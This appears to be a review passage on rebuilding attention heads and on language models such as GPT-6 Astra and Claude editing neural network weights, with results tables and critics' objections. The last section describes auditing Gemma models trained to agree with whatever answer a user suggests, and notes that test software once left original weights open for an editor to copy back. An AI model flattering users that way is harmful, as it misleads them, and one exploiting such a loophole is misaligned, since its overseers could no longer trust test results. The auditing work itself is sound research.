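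A replacement for head 10.7 would also have to respond to changes elsewhere in the model. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads in the name task, head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The ablation weakened the model's prediction of the name, so these two heads suppressed it less. A hand-written head that suppressed names by a fixed amount might match head 10.7 in the intact model but behave quite differently from it after an ablation.

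### Programs for a quarter of the heads

Explaining one head this thoroughly takes a lot of work, so Hayes and colleagues automated the search for rules. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a program for each head from a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories. It then revised each program once, using the program's best and worst predictions. The final library held 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150.

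The program that best fits a head was usually written for a different head. This was the case 95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% of the time in TinyLlama, where choosing from the whole library raised the average similarity from 0.28 to 0.67. Many programs therefore describe generic patterns that suit many heads, such as attending mostly to the first token. A good fit is weaker evidence about a particular head when the same program fits hundreds of others.

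The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, so their main result covers the quarter of heads that were easiest to replace. The 16% average rise in perplexity is the lowest of the results and corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.15. They measured the perplexity rise on the same kind of stories that the programs came from.

They compared the programs with two controls, replacing heads in the same order each time:

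- Setting each head's contribution to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, this did more damage than the programs at every level tested. TinyLlama was the exception, because the best-matched quarter of its heads did little to begin with.
- Giving each head a program from the wrong category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

A program that does no better than deletion has a recovery fraction of about zero, even if perplexity rises only slightly. In TinyLlama, the programs start to help only when they replace heads that contribute more. The GPT-2 and Llama results are better evidence that programs capture something useful, because deletion did worse than the programs from the start.

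The wrong-category control is less informative than its huge effect suggests. A head that mostly attends to the first token usually writes very little to the residual stream. It writes much more when its attention is moved to ordinary words, so almost any program that does this could cause serious damage. The categories also overlap. None of the three models passed the researchers' own check, which required clearly different average patterns between categories.

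Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant drop with as many as 30% to 40% of heads replaced. But each set had only 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the tests could miss a modest decline. Deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. They suggest that the slight improvements at low replacement levels may come from removing heads rather than from the programs that replaced them.

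### Patterns that ignore the text

Some heads don't need a program that reads the text at all. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) describes replacing heads in pretrained models with constant attention patterns. To find suitable heads, the researchers mixed each head's own pattern A with a constant pattern C:

B = λA + (1 − λ)C

They started every head at λ = 0.5 and adjusted the values while training a classifier on the model's output. A low final value meant the head depended little on its input, and they replaced the heads with the lowest values.

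Li and colleagues tried the same idea in September 2026 with models that generate text. They looked for heads whose attention varied least from one text to another and gave each a fixed pattern based on its average. Their compact version has one preference α for each position and another, ρ, for each distance:

A_ij = exp(α_j + ρ_(i−j)) / Σ_m exp(α_m + ρ_(i−m)), over positions m up to i

For a text of 4,096 tokens, the replacement attention pattern takes 8,192 numbers per head, compared with 98,304 in a head's query and key matrices in the smallest model. The pattern can express attention to the first token or the previous token, but not induction, because no term depends on what the tokens are. The head keeps its value and output weights, so it still moves information from the current text.

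They applied this to an already trained Qwen3-4B, choosing heads from 512 sample texts and testing the result on five tasks without further training. In their main experiments, they replaced the patterns halfway through training and trained the rest of the model for the second half. Replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads raised final perplexity by 0.77% in a 124-million-parameter model and by 0.51% in a billion-parameter model.

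Those rises are far smaller than the 16% that Hayes and colleagues report, but the comparison is unfair because the smaller model's other weights had about 1.2 billion tokens of further training to adapt to the fixed patterns. With up to a quarter of the heads replaced, even patterns with random preferences did nearly as well as the fitted averages. Low perplexity after so much training is therefore weak evidence that a particular pattern describes what the original head did.

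The choice of heads made more difference, as picking random heads from the same layers nearly doubled the rise in perplexity. The selected heads spread their attention more widely than the others in their layers, with 19.0% on the latest 64 tokens compared with 40.7%. Most of the selected heads probably have little in common with the sharply focused heads of the induction circuit.

With the same amount of training data, fixing the attention patterns of these heads worked better than deleting the heads, so their mixing of information across the text was somewhat useful, and the model may still need a head whose attention is easy to predict. But in longer runs, deleting a different set of heads, the ones the loss depended on least, gave lower perplexity than fixing patterns.

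### The replacements compared

The results below use different measures, so the methods can't be ranked by their percentages. Only the Redwood figures are recovery fractions based on loss. The copy-suppression figures use KL divergence, and the last two rows give the damage that remained rather than the share repaired.

| Study | Model | What the researchers replaced | What they left as trained | Result |
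|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curve Circuits* | InceptionV1, for images | A curve-detecting circuit, rewritten as a separate network | None of the circuit's weights | Similar responses to synthetic curves, but not robust to colour or texture |
| Huang and colleagues | Small transformer that copies strings | All operations left after pruning, with library matrices | None of the attention weights | Same predictions on at least 90% of inputs |
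| Redwood Research | Two-layer transformers without MLPs | Attention pattern of the previous-token head | Its value and output weights, and the rest of the model | 99% of the loss gap |
| Redwood Research | Two-layer transformers without MLPs | Attention pattern of the induction head | Its value and output weights, and the rest of the model | About 65%, or 75% with longer matches |
| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 small, head 10.7 | Parts of the output outside the stated rule, removed or averaged | All weights, including those that set the strength of attention | 76.9% of the effect on predictions |
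| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 small, head 10.7 | Query input, narrowed to each candidate token's output direction | All weights | 25%, or 61% with related words and fitted corrections |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3B | Attention patterns of 25% of heads | Value and output weights, and all other heads | Perplexity up by as little as 16% on average |
| Li and colleagues | 124-million-parameter model | Attention patterns of 25% of heads, halfway through training | Nothing held fixed, as all other weights kept training | Perplexity up by 0.77% |

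## Letting a language model edit the weights

In November 2026, several groups had language models do the weight editing that the earlier sections leave to a researcher. Takehi and colleagues, at MIT, reported on 2 November that GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write neural network weights without gradients or training loops. They call this weight-space programming. In their best-known result, the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, rose sixfold on a set of maths problems after Astra edited its weights. The edit repaired a fault the model already had. Nobody had ablated an attention head, and Astra didn't rebuild one.

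The experiments cover three easily confused tasks: writing a small network from scratch, repairing a failing controller, and editing a trained language model. honnibal points out that the methods also differed. Astra read printed weights without tools only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. To edit Qwen, it wrote Python code and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text.

### Small networks written from zero

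Astra wrote networks for three simplified Atari games, each in a single reply and with no chance to test them. Maier compares their scores with those of networks trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Astra's Breakout network averaged 517.4 points, against 25.3 for the PPO network. Its Asterix network scored slightly lower than PPO's (53.2 against 55.2), and its Seaquest network scored much lower (53.1 against 88.9).

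It also wrote a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9×9 board. Written without any test runs, the network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. A version that Astra wrote with 50 batches of test runs won 70% to 79%.

Maier describes this as compiling. Astra worked out a program, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and turned it into weights. This is the same kind of work as writing the toy induction circuit, and it doesn't require understanding trained weights. Maier also notes that there is no comparison with the same program written as ordinary code.

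Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on other games, and the results show how simple such a program can be. For CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, Claude computed

s = x + 1.7x′ + 19θ + 3.5θ′

and pushed left or right depending on the sign of s. Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the primes mark their rates of change. Only six of the network's 4,610 numbers were nonzero, and it got the maximum score in all three attempts.

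Claude did worse where it knew no good formula. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-jointed arm upright, its two finished networks averaged −283 and −173, while PPO reached −91 after only 100,000 steps. But with five batches of test runs, Claude wrote a network that scored −85.

### Repairs that replace the controller

The repair task began with a trained network that drove a car into a ramp and stalled. The car needed to back up before jumping, and it failed in all 256 episodes. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network then drives as before.

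Claude's repairs were more drastic. One network drove an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, but it had learned only to push right. Claude made one hidden unit compute tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity, to detect the direction of motion. It then made the car push in that direction. Success rose from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts. In four of them, Claude also disconnected the other units in that layer.

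For a spacecraft that hovered instead of landing, Claude rebuilt from memory a controller that comes with the simulation software. The best version landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes. Kundu calls these edits grafts rather than repairs.

Cutting off trained units and installing a known algorithm in their place resembles the procedure for rebuilding a head, but these networks had no attention heads. The units had also never done the algorithm's job, so the edit could not restore a lost function or test an explanation of a trained mechanism.

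### How Astra stopped Qwen from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Its developers warn about these loops in the model's documentation, and the prompt given to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the edit, based on the logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream separately over the looping texts and the productive ones, and took the difference between the two averages. The loop direction, u, is this difference scaled to length one.

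Astra then changed what two MLPs write along u. An MLP in this model computes 3,584 activations h_j and multiplies each by a column w_j of its output matrix, so it adds Σ h_j w_j to the residual stream. The edit to a column is

w_j → w_j − α (u · w_j) u

If a column writes 0.2 along u, α = 1 removes that part and α = 6 turns it into −1.0, so the column now pushes the model away from looping. On training problems, the unedited model scored about 9%, and an edit along a random direction instead of u reached only 12.5%. Astra tried several versions of the edit along u in layers 15 and 19:

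| Columns changed in each layer | Strength (α) | Share of training problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

The last version became the final edit. In each of the two layers, it covers the 64 columns that wrote most strongly along u in looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Finding the direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours.

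The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. The score on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only with maths problems. The random direction had little effect, so the gain depended on what Astra had found about the loops.

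These numbers are weak evidence of new mathematical ability. When Astra tried the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that in an independent re-run, the unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning switched off, as it is by default, so it already had most of the ability.

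The method was also unreliable. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget of test batches, and the run with 25 batches reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

### The same gain from a different edit

Claude raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. It rescaled the final normalisation and changed the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, presumably lowering the first and raising the second. These edits acted on the model's output and left the loop direction unchanged.

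Rescaling the normalisation works like changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Halving every logit has the same effect as doubling the temperature. This flattens the model's predictions, making it easier to leave a loop. Kundu tested the rescaling alone and got 20.9% to 22.1% on MATH-500, about a third of the full gain. The rescaling alone also produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval. On Gemma, Claude's edits changed the score by −0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

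Two quite different edits therefore had about the same effect on the same fault, so a rise in the score is weak evidence for the explanation given for an edit. Astra's random control supports its account of a loop direction, but Claude's result shows that an edit can repair the fault without touching that direction.

### Sixteen searches and four removed heads

In a larger study, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for seven benchmarks, with 50 requests to run the model in each search. Their software blocked changes to the embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer, which ruled out the route Claude took. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches.

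The best maths edit changed 1,023 weights. Astra took the output directions of words that signal doubt, such as "Wait" and "However", and subtracted those of words that signal progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted the result from the output column of one MLP neuron in layer 23. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.35% to 37.80%.

Astra also tested alternatives on 48 problems with a shorter token limit. The original model solved 6, the edited model 20, and a model with the neuron removed 4. A model edited with a random direction of the same size solved 10. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the neuron in almost any way, though 48 problems are too few to be sure.

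Two repeat searches edited the same matrix, but one changed about a million values and gained 5.00 points, while the other changed nearly two million and gained 27.30.

Some of these edits changed attention heads, unlike the edits described so far. Hu and colleagues list four candidate edits that removed a head by setting its output block to zero, the same operation as the weight-level ablation described earlier. The other edits in the table only changed the size or direction of the heads' output.

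| Model and benchmark | Change | Held-out score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Layer 15, head 6 removed | 25.25% → 29.67% | Yes |
| 0.8B, SciCode (scientific programming) | Layer 23, head 5 removed, one MLP column reversed and doubled | 0% → 0% | Yes |
| 0.8B, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Layer 15, head 7 removed | 34.17% → 35.07% | No |
| 9B, GPQA Diamond | Layer 23, head 9 removed | 80.05% → 81.06% | No |
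| 0.8B, IFEval | Layer 15, head 7, one output direction multiplied by −6 | 21.40% → 58.12% | Yes |
| 0.8B, SciBench (science calculations) | Three heads halved, one MLP column reversed | 1.38% → 18.49% | Yes |
| 9B, SciCode | Layer 23, head 9 multiplied by 2.5 | 1.54% → 3.08% | Yes |

Astra kept two of the four removals. The better result was on GPQA, where the edited model answered about nine more of the 198 questions correctly, but the original model had scored at the level of guessing on these four-option questions. The SciCode edit raised the score on development tasks from 11.11% to 50% during the search, but those tasks gave the model correct code for the earlier steps. In the final test, the model had to write the code for a whole chain of steps itself, and neither the original nor the edited model completed a chain.

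Astra dropped the other two after further tests. In the 9B model, removing head 9 had raised the development score by 6.25 points on the first questions, but on new questions the number of correct answers fell from 261 to 259 out of 360.

None of these removals led to a rebuild. Astra removed heads because the model seemed better without them, but a rebuild needs heads whose removal lowers the score, so that a replacement has lost performance to restore.

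The IFEval edit comes closest to rewriting a head. Using the notation of the earlier sections, it is

W_O → (I − 7uuᵀ) W_O

where u is a direction of length one. The head attends to the same places and writes the same things in every other direction, but it writes −6 times as much along u. Astra found u by comparing the head's effect late in a text with its effect early on. This changes the OV circuit of a trained head with a clear purpose, and the benefit was large. But nearly everything the head does still comes from its trained weights, including where it attends.

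The edits often affected tasks they weren't written for. The maths edit raised the SciBench score to 21.48%, more than the edit Astra wrote for SciBench did. A common cause, such as answers that never finish, would explain this better than separate improvements in each subject. The 9B model, which already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, gained at most about three points on any benchmark.

### Repairing deliberate damage

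In one experiment from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged Qwen3.5-27B by overwriting eight rows of one MLP output matrix with noise 200 times as strong as the usual variation in its weights. Accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 58.5% to zero. They then asked an intact copy of the model to repair the damaged one, and told it only that some values were corrupt.

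The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight beyond 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and in 19 others that it wrongly suspected were damaged. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, a recovery of 56%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, a recovery of 94%.

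The repair restored none of the original values. The largest weight in the eight damaged rows was 0.071 before the damage, 10.1 after it, and 0.108 after the repair, but the repaired values had no correlation with the originals. In the terms Li and Janson use for ablation, the damage deleted what the rows contributed and also injected very strong false information, and the repair addressed only the false information.

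The 94% recovery was possible because the model could apparently work without those rows. Setting them to zero would be a natural comparison. In a rebuild, comparing against the mean-ablation baseline helps avoid mistaking the removal of such noise for a restored computation.

Fan and colleagues also tried smaller models from the same family. The 2B model made no edits, and the 4B and 9B models failed to repair their damaged copies. The 27B model gained up to 6.6 points by editing its own undamaged weights, mainly because more of its answers finished within the token limit.

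### What the critics dispute

Takehi and colleagues wrote that language models handle weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Critics challenged both the comparison with humans and the comparison with conventional algorithms.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a smart human researcher could do all the tasks. In the test where Astra named the game a network had learned, the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and three lines of Python could draw a revealing map of the weights. honnibal says much the same about the Qwen edit, but adds that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reproduced one of the reading tasks with a model running on a laptop,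 so that skill isn't limited to the strongest models.

A more technical objection is that the Qwen edit is really activation steering, a standard method that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, make this case, and the algebra supports them. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the full change to the matrix is a product of two vectors:

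ΔW = u vᵀ, so ΔW h = (v · h) u

The edit therefore adds a multiple of u to the residual stream, determined by the activations h. Adding the same quantity at run time would have the same effect, apart from rounding. Storing the edit in the weights means the model needs no extra code, but the method isn't new.

Wang and colleagues improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength of the push. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own outputs.

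Barry showed that a conventional algorithm could do most of the search. Once u is fixed, the remaining task is to choose v so that it pushes strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient standard solvers:

minimise Σ |v_j|

subject to v · h_t ≤ −δ for looping tokens, and |v · h_t| ≤ ε for productive tokens

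Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance elsewhere. No v satisfied every constraint, so Barry allowed violations but penalised them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to make most entries exactly zero, so solving the program determines which columns to use as well as their strengths. Each solution took about a minute.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
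|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The count for Astra's edit is slightly below 131,072, probably because rounding left some weights unchanged. For the last row, Barry found the direction with a simple repetition detector instead of with Astra's texts.

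The linear program matched Astra's edit with an eighth of the changes, which is strong evidence against the claim about conventional algorithms. But the program only calculated the weight changes. Barry already knew that looping was the problem and took the two layers from Astra's edit.

According to the original post, editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add an ability the model lacked, which concedes part of the critics' case. The released logs made much of this criticism possible.

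### What this means for rebuilding a head

The small-network results show that language models can compile a known algorithm into working weights, sometimes without testing the result. But those controllers had few inputs, and the editor could choose how to use the hidden units. An attention head in a trained language model has to work with the model's existing directions, dimensions and position encoding.

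None of the language-model edits meets that challenge. They suppress, rescale or redirect something the model already computes, or cap weights that are far too large. Adding a fixed direction is not enough to create an induction head, because the head's queries and keys must match at the right earlier token in each new text. No one has yet demonstrated installing a missing ability of that kind in a trained language model.

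In Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, a language model writes a program that fills large tables with statistics from a body of text. These tables make up most of the new model's stored weights. Gradient descent trains a transformer with 103 million parameters on top of them, so the attention heads are still learned rather than written. Perplexity was 11% lower than in a model with the same number of parameters but no tables.

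For now, language models may be more useful for deciding what to rebuild. Besides reading copying heads from weights, Claude examined pairs of Gemma models in which one had learned to agree with any answer the user suggested. From the weights alone, it picked the agreeable model in all six attempts, while Astra had failed in all four of its own. But the heads Claude named failed Kundu's test, which checked whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model than in the other. When Claude could also see attention patterns on texts it had written, the heads it named passed all six times. Its weights-only answers were about what the heads copy, so an attention test can't disprove them, but a specification based on them would still need checking on real text.

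A direct test of rebuilding would be to remove the induction heads from a small language model, give an editor the remaining weights and a limited number of test runs, and compare its replacement with the controls described earlier. The editor must not have access to the original weights, since it could copy them back. Kundu discovered that an early version of the test software had left the original Gemma model readable, and Fan and colleagues didn't block access to the undamaged weights, although the model's code never opened them. The induction circuit has also been published, so an editor could succeed by recalling it, as Claude recalled the landing controller. A head whose algorithm nobody has published would be a harder test of whether the editor had worked out the computation itself.
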